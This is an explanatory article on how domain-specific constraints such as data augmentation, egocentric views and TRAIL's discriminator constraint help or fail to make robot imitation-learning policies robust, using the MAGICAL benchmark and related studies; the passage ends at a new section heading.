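# Domain-Specific Constraints for Robust Imitation Learning

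## How imitation fails and what it means to restrict the learner

Imitation learning programs a machine by example. A person performs a task several times while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the recordings, which is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. Engineers use the method for robot arms and cars, and it is most useful where the right behaviour is easy to show but hard to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

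The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised prediction. Given K recorded pairs of a state s and the demonstrator's action a, the algorithm adjusts the policy π to make the average squared error small:

L(π) = (1/K) Σ ‖a − π(s)‖²

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss for policies that output a single action. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses the log loss, L(π) = −E[log π(a | s)], for policies that output a probability for each action. The log loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions. If the policy's output is a bell curve of fixed width, minimising one loss is the same as minimising the other.

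Both losses depend only on the recorded states, so they do not restrict what the policy does in other states, which a robot in use soon reaches. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the most straightforward remedy is often to "constrain the solution space to exclude common failure modes", and they note that such constraints are generally domain-specific, meaning that they rest on facts about the task. This leaves open whether such a constraint works better than a penalty that requires no knowledge of the task, and what happens when the supposed fact is false.

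### What goes wrong

Some policies memorise where objects were in the demonstrations. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, tests policies with objects in almost the same positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) moved the objects and tested three vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It reports success rates above 90% for these models on the original tasks. When the object moved by more than 0.2 units, the success rates of two of them, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero, and the arm headed for the old location. When the target bottle was removed from the scene, the gripper still closed where the bottle had been.

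The third model, π0.5, did somewhat better. Using results from the first version of LIBERO-PRO, *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports average scores for π0.5 of 20.8% when positions change and 96.0% when only the objects' appearance changes. The second score does not by itself show robustness to appearance, because a policy that replays a path to a fixed spot would also score well on restyled objects that have not moved. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this apparent stability to overfitting.

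Memorising can be useful. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy (one that produces a short sequence of actions by removing noise from a random sequence in steps) on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. When they put the cup between those positions, the arm followed one of the neighbouring recordings almost exactly instead of taking a path between them. Even a picture of a cat produced one of the recorded motions. He and colleagues think the method works with so little data because the policy looks up a new sequence every time the camera image changes. This presumably stops working when no recording is close enough to the current situation.

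Other policies rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the demonstrator's action in the training data but isn't the reason for it. *Equivariance and Invariance Inductive Bias for Learning from Insufficient Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from image classification. If every swan in the training set is white, a classifier can use "white" in place of "swan" without increasing its training error. According to the paper, a classifier is likely to do so because networks learn simple features such as colour early, and once those features suffice, little error remains for training to correct. In imitation learning, this problem is often called causal confusion.

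Imitation also suffers from compounding error. A slightly wrong action takes the system slightly off the demonstrated path, where the policy has less demonstration data to draw on and its next error tends to be larger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this as a case of covariate shift, the mismatch between the states the expert visited and those the learner's own actions lead to.

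### Why the demonstrations leave the policy open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the same source as the training set. Their example is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where a whole line or plane of solutions satisfies every equation. They trained networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times each, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The copies performed equally well on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which are evaluations under deliberately changed conditions.

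Robot policies show the same pattern. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) compares two policies with identical encoders on a simulated box-closing task, one trained by plain regression and one trained to generate actions step by step. Both had high success rates under training conditions, but the generative policy performed much better under perturbation. The scores under training conditions did not reveal this difference.

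D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a similar failure, in which the most accurate predictor on the training data relies on the wrong feature. For example, skin lesion classifiers have learned to use the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink reflects a doctor's judgment, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate predictor has to use it, and a constraint that hides the ink will lower the held-out score. Under underspecification, a good predictor with the same score is already available, so the right constraint does not lower the score on familiar data, but its benefit cannot be measured on that data either.

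### A cup and a bowl

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a robot that learns to fetch a coffee cup from a counter where a bowl always stands next to the cup. In their experiments, existing methods could learn to attend to the bowl, and the robot then failed when the bowl was absent. They explain this with linear algebra. Let the rows of X be the recorded inputs and W\* the weights that the human in effect uses. If XV = 0 for some non-zero V, then W\* + V produces the same actions on the training data as W\*. Dai and colleagues claim this for any correlation between inputs, but the argument holds only when the inputs are exactly linearly dependent. A strong but imperfect correlation leaves a single best solution, though a little noise can change that solution a lot.

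A version with numbers makes the point easier to see. Measure positions in centimetres along the edge of the counter. The cup is at x1, the bowl at x2, and the hand should go to x1. The policy is linear:

hand = w1·x1 + w2·x2

In every demonstration the bowl stands directly in front of the cup, so x1 = x2, and the hand goes to (w1 + w2)·x1. Any weights with w1 + w2 = 1 therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly. With such weights, if the cup is at 30 cm and the bowl is at 40 cm, the hand misses the cup by 10 cm times the size of w2.

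| How the weights were chosen | w1 (cup) | w2 (bowl) | Hand goes to | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary perfect fit | 3 | −2 | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Small ridge penalty | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 35 cm | 5 cm |
| Correct constraint, w2 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 cm | 0 cm |
| Wrong constraint, w1 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 cm | 10 cm |

The ridge penalty in the second row is the standard generic regulariser. It adds λ(w1² + w2²) to the loss, which pulls all weights towards zero. If m is the average of x1² over the demonstrations, the loss is smallest at w1 = w2 = m/(2m + λ), which approaches 0.5 as λ shrinks. Ridge regression also splits weight evenly among larger sets of identical predictors. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* notes that it gives each of k identical predictors 1/k of the coefficient that one would get alone.

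The penalty helps by ruling out extreme solutions such as (3, −2). But it cannot distinguish the cup from the bowl at any strength, because both the penalty and the data treat the two weights alike. Raising λ only increases the error in familiar scenes. At λ = m, both weights are one third, so the hand stops at 20 cm when the cup and the bowl are both at 30 cm.

One more demonstration, with the cup at 30 and the bowl at 40, would have determined the weights. It would require 30·w1 + 40·w2 = 30, which together with w1 + w2 = 1 gives w2 = 0. The constraint supplies the information that this missing demonstration would have provided. A wrong constraint is dangerous because it also fits every existing recording perfectly, but it produces twice the error of the penalty that used no domain knowledge.

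### Forms a constraint can take

Many constraints concern what should happen to the output when the input changes in a known way. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Let g be a transformation from some set G, such as the set of all rotations, and let g·x be the transformed input. A function f is invariant if

f(g·x) = f(x) for all g in G

and equivariant if

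f(g·x) = ρ(g)·f(x) for all g in G

where ρ(g) is a known transformation of the output. Rotating a scene should not change the name of the object in it (invariance), but it should rotate the direction in which a robot reaches (equivariance).

A constraint can be true of the task without fixing the imitation failure. In the kitchen example, requiring invariance to movements of the bowl forces w2 = 0, which solves the problem. The task is also equivariant to movements of the whole scene, so if the cup and bowl both shift by 5 cm, the hand should too. But every policy that fits the data has w1 + w2 = 1 and therefore already satisfies this constraint, so imposing it would not rule out any of those that follow the bowl.

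An engineer can impose a constraint at several points. The bluntest method is to delete the bowl's position from the policy's inputs. The engineer can also build in a fact by changing coordinates, for instance by measuring the cup's position from the hand instead of from the corner of the room. A convolutional network builds a constraint into the architecture by applying the same weights at every location in an image, so its features shift when the image shifts. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the recordings, in this case with the bowl moved and the action unchanged. The loss can also include an extra term, such as a penalty μ·w2² on the bowl's weight alone.

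Some of these constraints are hard, meaning the learner cannot represent the policies they exclude. Others are soft and only penalize policies that violate them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since the world may obey a symmetry only approximately. It recommends a flexible model with a preference for the symmetric solution. The evidence comes largely from *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021), which turned hard architectural constraints into soft ones. The resulting models matched the strictly constrained ones where the symmetry was exact and were resilient where it was approximate or misspecified.

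That is a good argument when the training data reveal the misspecification, but it doesn't apply to the kitchen example, where the data are underdetermined and so contain no evidence that could override even a soft constraint. Adding the soft penalty μ·w2² to the loss puts the minimum at exactly (1, 0) for any positive μ, however small. If the penalty is mistakenly placed on the cup's weight instead, the minimum is at (0, 1), with the full 10 cm error.

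### Generic or domain-specific

Ridge penalties, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, are generic constraints because an engineer can apply them without knowing whether the robot is pouring coffee or folding shirts. Penalties on the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the actions change as each input changes, are also generic. Christie and colleagues object that such penalties dampen every response. A robot should ignore moving clutter in the background but react when its target moves, and a uniform penalty weakens both reactions. Deleting the bowl from the input is clearly domain-specific, since it assumes that bowls do not matter to this task.

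Augmentation is a general procedure: transform the input, decide what the action should now be, and add the pair to the training set. But the choice of transformation is a claim about the task. The same few lines of software can produce copies with the bowl moved and the action unchanged, which push w2 to zero, or copies with the cup moved and the action unchanged, which push w1 to zero.

Even standard image transformations rely on assumptions of this kind. Random colour changes assume that colour is irrelevant, and Dai and colleagues warn that they can confuse a robot whose user wants it to pick objects of a particular colour. Wang and colleagues observe that an object's location is irrelevant to naming it but essential to finding it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a test bed for image classifiers under changed conditions, which allowed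 crops, flips and colour changes on photographs. It ruled out rotating the training images in a set of handwritten digits that differ between training and test only by rotation, because that would have used too much prior knowledge of the answer. This ban makes sense for a benchmark of general-purpose algorithms, but someone deploying a robot wants to use that kind of knowledge.

### What a fair test needs

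If adding a constraint raises the success rate, an engineer can attribute the improvement to the constraint only if the policies with and without it are otherwise the same, including their demonstrations and network. Research on generative robot policies shows how easy it is to misidentify the cause of an improvement. These policies often outperform plain regression, and researchers had several popular explanations for this. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, varied the components one at a time over 28 behaviour cloning benchmarks, rejected a number of those explanations, and matched the performance with a simple two-step policy.

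The generic baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method receives. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms, including ordinary training, and tried 20 randomly drawn settings for each. Ordinary training, carefully implemented with standard augmentation, performed as well as the specialised methods. It also beat the best published result on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by 85.7% to 84.5%. Most earlier work on PACS used a smaller network, so that gap proves little, and the comparison among the nine algorithms is better evidence.

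It is difficult to choose data for tuning λ. In the kitchen, held-out recordings with the bowl in its usual place would always select a λ near zero, while tuning on scenes with the bowl moved would use the test for training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings on the test conditions is not a valid way to benchmark, and they ask researchers to state a rule for choosing each method's settings.

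Finally, researchers have to measure the shift by running the policies in changed conditions and reporting what changed and by how much. Scores on the unchanged task are a poor substitute. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest average on the standard tasks but fell to 73.91% under perturbation, while OpenPI, which had ranked below several other models, kept 85.31%. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes only the robot's set-up, such as camera placement. Nine models had scored between 93% and 98% on the standard version. Eight of them went through the full test, and their pooled success fell to 76.7% at medium severity and 50.9% at the highest.

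Small samples make all of this harder on physical robots, where comparisons often use 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). With 20 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 16 percentage points, so a 15-point gain could easily be luck. Training only one network per method also gives weak evidence about which method is better, because D'Amour and colleagues found that a new random seed can change how a network behaves under stress.

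## The MAGICAL benchmark: image augmentation and the agent's point of view

Toyer and colleagues built the MAGICAL benchmark because researchers usually tested imitation learning in the environment where they had recorded the demonstrations, which rewards exact reproduction. MAGICAL provides demonstrations in one setting and scores the policy in others. The 2020 study trained the same network with and without two domain-specific constraints. The networks were small and learned from scratch, so their absolute scores don't show how well current robot models would perform, but the comparisons between versions are still useful.

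### One starting state, seven kinds of change

The MAGICAL world is a flat square workspace containing movable blocks, coloured goal regions and a robot with a gripper. The blocks are squares, pentagons, stars or circles, in red, green, blue or yellow. At each step the robot chooses one of 18 actions, which combine driving, turning and closing the gripper. Its input is the last four camera images, which cover about half a second.

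There are eight tasks. In MoveToRegion the robot only has to drive into a goal region. In MoveToCorner it pushes a block to the opposite corner, and in MakeLine it arranges all the blocks in a line. In MatchRegions it has to push every block of the region's colour, and no others, into the region. In FindDupe it has to find a copy of a block that already lies in the region, and in FixColour it has to push out the one block whose colour doesn't match its region. ClusterColour and ClusterShape are sorting tasks. Every task has a score from 0 to 1, and a perfect demonstrator would get 1.

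Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations per task, all from one fixed starting state, and gave each training run ten of them. They then tested each policy in the original setting and in up to seven variants:

- **Jitter** shifts and turns the robot and the objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- **Layout** places them at random.
- **Colour** reassigns the colours.
- **Shape** reassigns the shapes of the blocks.
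- **CountPlus** changes the number of blocks, together with their shapes, colours and positions.
- **Dynamics** slightly changes friction and motor strength.
- **All** combines every variant that applies to the task.

MoveToCorner has no Layout variant, because a block that starts just anywhere would leave it unclear which corner the demonstrator meant.

The fixed starting state leaves the policy underdetermined, as the bowl did in the kitchen example. A robot that drives a memorised path and one that looks for the goal region and drives to it both get full marks in the original setting, but the Layout variant distinguishes them.

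### The two constraints

To rule out the common failures, Toyer and colleagues tried augmentation and a change of viewpoint. Their augmentation shifted each training image by up to 5% of its width and height, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, changed its colours slightly and added noise, but kept the recorded action the same. They justified this with two facts about the domain: moving an object slightly does not change a task's score, and human observers hardly notice small changes in colour or image detail.

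The viewpoint constraint is an egocentric view, in which the camera moves and turns with the robot, so the robot always appears at the same place and facing the same way. In an allocentric view, the camera shows the whole workspace from a fixed position, so the robot moves around in the picture. The egocentric view removes the robot's absolute position from the picture but often hides part of the workspace. A related practice expresses a robot arm's actions relative to its hand, but here only the input changes. The study used egocentric images with augmentation by default and removed one constraint at a time.

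It did so for two learning methods. One was behaviour cloning. The other was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. The policy acts in the environment, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. If D(s) is the probability the discriminator gives that situation s came from the demonstrator, it learns to maximise

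E_demonstrator[log D(s)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s))]

The policy then learns by trial and error to maximize a reward that increases with D, commonly −log(1 − D(s)). In MAGICAL, the discriminator's input includes the robot's action as well as the image. Toyer and colleagues augmented only the discriminator's images, because augmenting the policy's images made GAIL unstable.

These are the average scores over all tasks that have the variant:

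| Method | Original setting | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, both constraints | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| – allocentric view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| – no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| – noise and colour changes only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| – trained on all tasks at once | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
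| GAIL, both constraints | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| – allocentric view | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| – no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| – gradient penalty (WGAIL-GP) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| – trained on all tasks at once | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The published standard deviations for these averages are around 0.3 in many cells, which is larger than most of the differences between the averages, but they include the variation between tasks of very different difficulty. For example, behaviour cloning scores 0.86 on MoveToCorner under Jitter and 0.17 on ClusterColour. The results for individual tasks vary much less between training runs, so they are better evidence.

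### What augmentation did for behaviour cloning

| Task | Jitter, no augmentation | Jitter, augmentation | Layout, no augmentation | Layout, augmentation | Layout, augmentation, allocentric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | 0.77 | 0.86 | – | – | – |
| MoveToRegion | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| MatchRegions | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| MakeLine | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
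| FindDupe | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| FixColour | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| ClusterColour | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ClusterShape | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Augmentation raised the Jitter score on all eight tasks. Some of that gain reflects a better policy overall. On MakeLine, for instance, the score in the original setting also rose, from 0.19 to 0.48. FindDupe shows the effect on robustness more clearly, because augmentation doubled the Jitter score without improving the score in the original setting (0.94 without augmentation, 0.89 with it).

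Augmentation hardly changed the Layout scores, except on MakeLine. Each augmented copy pairs a slightly altered image with the action the demonstrator took at that moment, so the policy learns to act the same way when the image changes a little. Jitter requires little more than that, since its range is about the same as the augmentation's. In a Layout scene, however, the goal may be behind the robot, and the copies include the turn it needs only if a demonstration did. On FixColour, Toyer and colleagues saw the robot drive a similar forward arc wherever it started.

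A wider range of shifts and rotations would not solve this. If the goal is straight ahead and the augmentation rotates an egocentric image by 90 degrees, the goal appears to one side, but the rotated image is still labelled with the action "forward". The augmentation is valid only if the right action stays the same, which is roughly true for small rotations but false for large ones. Larger transformations would require changing the action too, which is a different kind of augmentation.

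In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) tested behaviour cloning on three MAGICAL tasks with five demonstrations each and averaged the scores over the variants. Augmentation raised the score from 0.28 to 0.43 on MatchRegions but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.74 on MoveToRegion. A repeat set of runs gave a smaller drop on MoveToRegion, from 0.78 to 0.75. Chen and colleagues point out that in MAGICAL the choice between left and right can depend on a few degrees of heading. Even a small rotation of the image can therefore make the demonstrated action wrong. If the region lies 3 degrees to the left and the demonstrator turns left, rotating the image by 5 degrees can put the region 2 degrees to the right while the action is still labelled "left".

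They found a much larger drop in score on finger-spin, a simulated task in which a jointed finger spins an object. Behaviour cloning scored 940 out of 1,000 without augmentation and 730 with it. The objects in this task stay in the same place, so shifting the image doesn't help. Chen and colleagues believe that rotating the image obscured the finger's angle, which determines the right action.

Toyer and colleagues included colour changes in the augmentation, but policies trained with only those changes and noise scored 0.33 on the Colour variant, the same as policies trained with no augmentation. The colour changes rotated hues by at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, which is far too little to turn a red block blue. The constraint was true but too weak. Full recolouring would have encoded the invariance needed in MakeLine, where colour is irrelevant. In MatchRegions it would have been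 safe only if the block and the matching region changed colour together. Policies generalised better to new shapes, even without shape augmentation, and the robots mostly had no trouble pushing blocks of an unfamiliar shape when shape was irrelevant.

### What the viewpoint did

Switching to an allocentric view cut behaviour cloning's Layout score from 0.14 to 0.04. More than half of that fall comes from one task, MoveToRegion, where the score dropped from 0.48 to 0.09. GAIL's score on this task fell from 0.71 to 0.08, even though it scored a perfect 1.00 in the original setting with either view.

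Toyer and colleagues report that with the egocentric view, the robot tended to turn in one direction until the region was in the middle of its view and then drove forward. This works wherever the region is. With the allocentric view, the robot often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner when the region had moved.

The egocentric view changed behaviour where augmentation had not, but mainly on MoveToRegion, the simplest task. A likely reason is that an egocentric image stays the same when the robot and everything around it move together, but changes when the objects move relative to each other. MoveToRegion has only one object, which the robot sees from a range of directions and distances during its ten demonstrations. MatchRegions has several blocks, and a new layout changes the order in which the robot should collect them and the directions in which it should push. The Layout score on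 MatchRegions was 0.07 with the egocentric view and 0.01 without it.

On the Colour variant, the allocentric view scored higher than the egocentric view, with 0.42 against 0.39 for behaviour cloning and 0.39 against 0.27 for GAIL. The gap for GAIL was largest on MoveToRegion, at 0.95 against 0.40. The Colour variant leaves the region where it was, so a policy that has memorised the way to one place can ignore the region and still succeed. Such a policy would do well when the colour changes and badly when the position changes, which matches the allocentric GAIL scores of 0.95 and 0.08. The higher Colour scores therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that the allocentric policy generalises better to new colours. The egocentric policy had to find the region in the image, so an unfamiliar colour could mislead it. The same doubt applies to π0.5's score on restyled objects in LIBERO-PRO.

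The egocentric view also lowered behaviour cloning's score on FixColour, which requires the robot to compare several regions. In the original setting, it scored 0.62 with the egocentric view and 0.88 with the allocentric view. Toyer and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it may arise because the egocentric camera leaves out parts of the workspace.

### GAIL and the generic alternatives

Augmentation mattered even more for GAIL, although only the discriminator received the altered images. Without augmentation, the average score in the original setting fell from 0.72 to 0.44. On FixColour and MoveToRegion, GAIL learned the original setting almost perfectly with or without augmentation, which makes these two tasks useful for isolating robustness. Augmentation raised the Layout score from 0.16 to 0.32 on FixColour and from 0.34 to 0.71 on MoveToRegion.

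This is a wider benefit than behaviour cloning got from the same transformations. GAIL's policy trains in the environment, so it can find actions that no demonstration contains if the reward guides it well, and augmentation seems to have improved the reward. The finger-spin results fit this explanation. On that task, Chen and colleagues' GAIL scored 868 when they augmented the discriminator's images, with a somewhat different set of transformations, and zero when they did not. Augmenting the policy's images had hurt behaviour cloning on the same task.

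The 2020 study also tried a generic constraint on the discriminator. WGAIL-GP replaces GAIL's objective with a different measure of distance between the two sets of behaviour, the Wasserstein distance, and adds the penalty

λ · E[(‖∇_s D(s, a)‖ − 1)²]

The gradient ∇_s D measures how fast the discriminator's output changes as the image changes. The penalty pulls the size of that gradient towards 1, which discourages abrupt changes without specifying which parts of the image matter. On average WGAIL-GP did about as badly as GAIL without augmentation. On FixColour, it learned the original setting well (0.93) but scored only 0.08 on Layout, compared with 0.32 for ordinary GAIL with both constraints.

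This is weak evidence against gradient penalties themselves. WGAIL-GP both changes the objective and adds the penalty, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Toyer and colleagues also list only one penalty strength, λ = 100, although they searched over ranges for many of GAIL's other settings.

Multi-task training is another option that doesn't require an engineer to say what is irrelevant. Toyer and colleagues trained one network on all eight tasks, with a separate final layer for each, hoping that the variety would teach it general facts about blocks and colours. For behaviour cloning, this raised the Jitter score on FixColour from 0.45 to 0.61, but the Colour score fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on MoveToCorner and from 0.60 to 0.31 on FindDupe. They suggest that the network may have used colour to recognise which task it was doing, in which case the extra data created a new shortcut.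 Multi-task GAIL failed to learn even the original setting on several tasks.

Chen and colleagues also tested representation learning, another generic approach, which trains most of the network on an auxiliary problem, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next one, before or during imitation. They tried five versions and supplied 150,000 additional time steps of random movement for this training. With pretraining, the five versions scored 0.41 to 0.42 on MatchRegions, against 0.43 for augmentation alone. On MoveToRegion they scored 0.81 to 0.83, which only makes up for the drop that augmentation had caused. Chen and colleagues concluded that representation learning adds little to a well-tuned baseline with augmentation. They argue that the auxiliary problems favour whatever is visually prominent, while the right action often depends on small local details.

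MAGICAL's direct successor, X-MAGICAL, introduced in *XIRL* (2021), instead tests whether one robot can learn from the demonstrations of another. It keeps the 2D world but has a single task, sweeping three objects into a zone, and four robots with differently shaped bodies. *Learn what matters* (2022) reports that learning from a representation restricted to the task-relevant part of the state significantly improved this transfer. That supports removing irrelevant inputs in general, but it does not show whether the policy would cope with a new layout. Labyrinth, a maze benchmark from *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025), may be the nearest later equivalent of MAGICAL's Layout test. It changes the structure of the maze and provides the optimal actions for comparison.

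### How a discriminator goes wrong

Researchers already knew that augmentation mattered for GAIL when MAGICAL appeared. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found that GAIL often fails when it learns from camera images because the discriminator relies on visual differences unrelated to the task.

At the start of training, the policy performs so badly that the discriminator can recognise it by its behaviour. As the policy improves, behaviour becomes a less useful clue, but the discriminator still has to distinguish the two sets of images. It therefore comes to depend on whatever else differs between them, such as the brightness of the room or the position of an unused object.

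With the reward −log(1 − D(s)), a discriminator that cannot tell the robot's images from the demonstrations outputs D = 0.5, which gives a reward of about 0.69. If it can identify the robot's images by their background, D might be 0.01 whether the robot has just grasped the block or is waving its arm about. The reward is then about 0.01 in both cases, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

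Żołna and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block. They collected 100 human demonstrations per task. GAIL could learn the basic task, but when they added a blue and a green block that the robot could ignore, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations.

Two checks support that diagnosis. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 more demonstrations that were not used to train the discriminator. It scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but classified the new ones as the robot's attempts. The researchers also started the robot's training episodes with block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer distinguished the robot from the human, and GAIL performed much better. Behaviour cloning did about equally well with and without the extra blocks, so the difficulty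 came from the discriminator.

### Constraining the discriminator

TRAIL, the remedy of Żołna and colleagues, requires the discriminator to fail to distinguish a set of images from the demonstrations from a set from the robot's episodes. The designer chooses the two sets so that only irrelevant features could distinguish them. The simplest choice is the first few frames of each demonstration and each robot episode. Neither the human nor the robot has done anything yet, so any difference between these frames can't be a difference in skill.

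Let G(A, B) be the usual discriminator objective on a batch A of demonstration images and a batch B of robot images. TRAIL maximises

G(A, B) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(A₀, B₀)

where A₀ and B₀ are batches of early frames. The bracket equals 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. As long as it does better than chance on them, training pushes it towards misclassifying them, and once its accuracy drops below one half the extra term disappears. The positions of the blue and green blocks are visible in the first frame, so the discriminator can't use them there without triggering the penalty. It can still learn that a red block in the air is a sign of a demonstration, because no block is in the air at the start.

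Żołna and colleagues argue that generic regularisation cannot do the same job. To give a useful reward, the discriminator must detect the red block's position, and a penalty that stopped it from detecting the other blocks' positions would also stop it from detecting the red block's. Strong regularisation could even make matters worse when the irrelevant cue is simpler to learn. The ridge penalty had the same difficulty with the cup and the bowl.

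Their experiments mostly agree with the argument. The main comparison is a fair one in the sense described earlier, because the baseline shares everything with TRAIL except the constraint, including a rule that restarts an episode once the robot seems to be succeeding. The maximum reward is 200. With the two extra blocks present, the results after up to 12 hours of training were roughly:

| | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
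|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | 180 | 10 |
| GAIL with early restarts | 30 | 5 |

Neither the constraint nor the augmentation helped much on its own. A flexible network can satisfy the constraint on the early frames and still recognise the same blocks later, once the arm has moved. Augmentation may have made this memorisation harder. Without the extra blocks, the constraint brought no gain on the lifting task, where GAIL with early restarts and augmentation reached about 165 and TRAIL about 155.

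The generic alternatives had mixed results. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of a network can amplify its input. They report that it did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks, and they give no scores. They had more success with a cruder restriction, replacing most of the discriminator with a fixed network of random weights and training only a small part on top. This version, combined with early restarts, beat behaviour cloning with the extra blocks present, though TRAIL did clearly better still. So a generic limit on what the discriminator can represent did help, which is unexpected given the argument against regularisation.

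TRAIL also solved a task in which the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations than in the robot's own episodes, while GAIL's performance fell despite augmentation and early restarts. The constraint doesn't need a list of such differences, but someone still has to know that the early frames contain nothing relevant, so Żołna and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it requires no knowledge about potential spurious cues. Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well on two tasks. Beyond 20, performance gradually declined, presumably because the later frames already show purposeful movement and the constraint then hides real differences in skill.

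TRAIL constrains the reward, and its benefit in these experiments was that the robot learned the task at all. Żołna and colleagues did not test the trained policy on separate variants like MAGICAL's, so their results do not show how it would respond to a new colour or layout.

Later work confirmed the problem in a more extreme form. *SeMAIL* (2023) gave the demonstrator and the learner different video backgrounds for the same simulated running task. With an existing method that kept the whole image, the discriminator's score was close to zero, and the learner got almost no useful signal. *SeMAIL* splits its internal model of the scene into task-relevant and irrelevant parts and gives the discriminator only the relevant part, which brought the score close to 0.5. Adversarial methods remain fragile when the demonstrations come from a different-looking source. In *Reinforcement Learning from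 Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026), two adversarial methods learned poorly and unstably on every group of tasks. The paper's own method, which uses a video prediction model to reward the robot, beat all the methods it was compared with on 9 of 12 tasks.

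## Driving policies: hiding the car's own past motion

The shortcuts in MAGICAL were features of the scene, such as a goal region that was always in the same place. A driving policy can also use the car's own recent motion as a shortcut. People drive smoothly, so this motion predicts the driver's next action very well but is seldom the reason for it. Several research groups have therefore hidden some or all of the car's past motion from the policy. They assume that good driving depends on the road and the other traffic, and that the car's last few movements add little.

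### When more input makes a policy worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings, but the first drives badly because it learns to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking rather than its cause.

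In general, the policy observes variables X1, …, Xn at one moment, and only some of them influence the expert's action A. The previous state and action affect all of them, so the others can be correlated with A too. Ordinary training estimates p(A | X), the probability of an action given what was observed. A robust policy requires p(A | do(X)), the probability of an action if somebody set the variables by hand. For example, switching the brake light on by hand would not make the expert brake.

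De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the observation. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the image. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the held-out error and the game score.

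The same happened in a driving study that they cite, *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which used the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the policy the car's past positions improved its held-out perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the policy drove in the game, the distance driven fell from 269 to 145 and the average number of interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94.

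The car's past motion helps to predict the recorded driving, just as the surgeon's ink helped to classify skin lesions, so an engineer who hides that motion should expect a worse score on held-out recordings.

### How a car stops and never restarts

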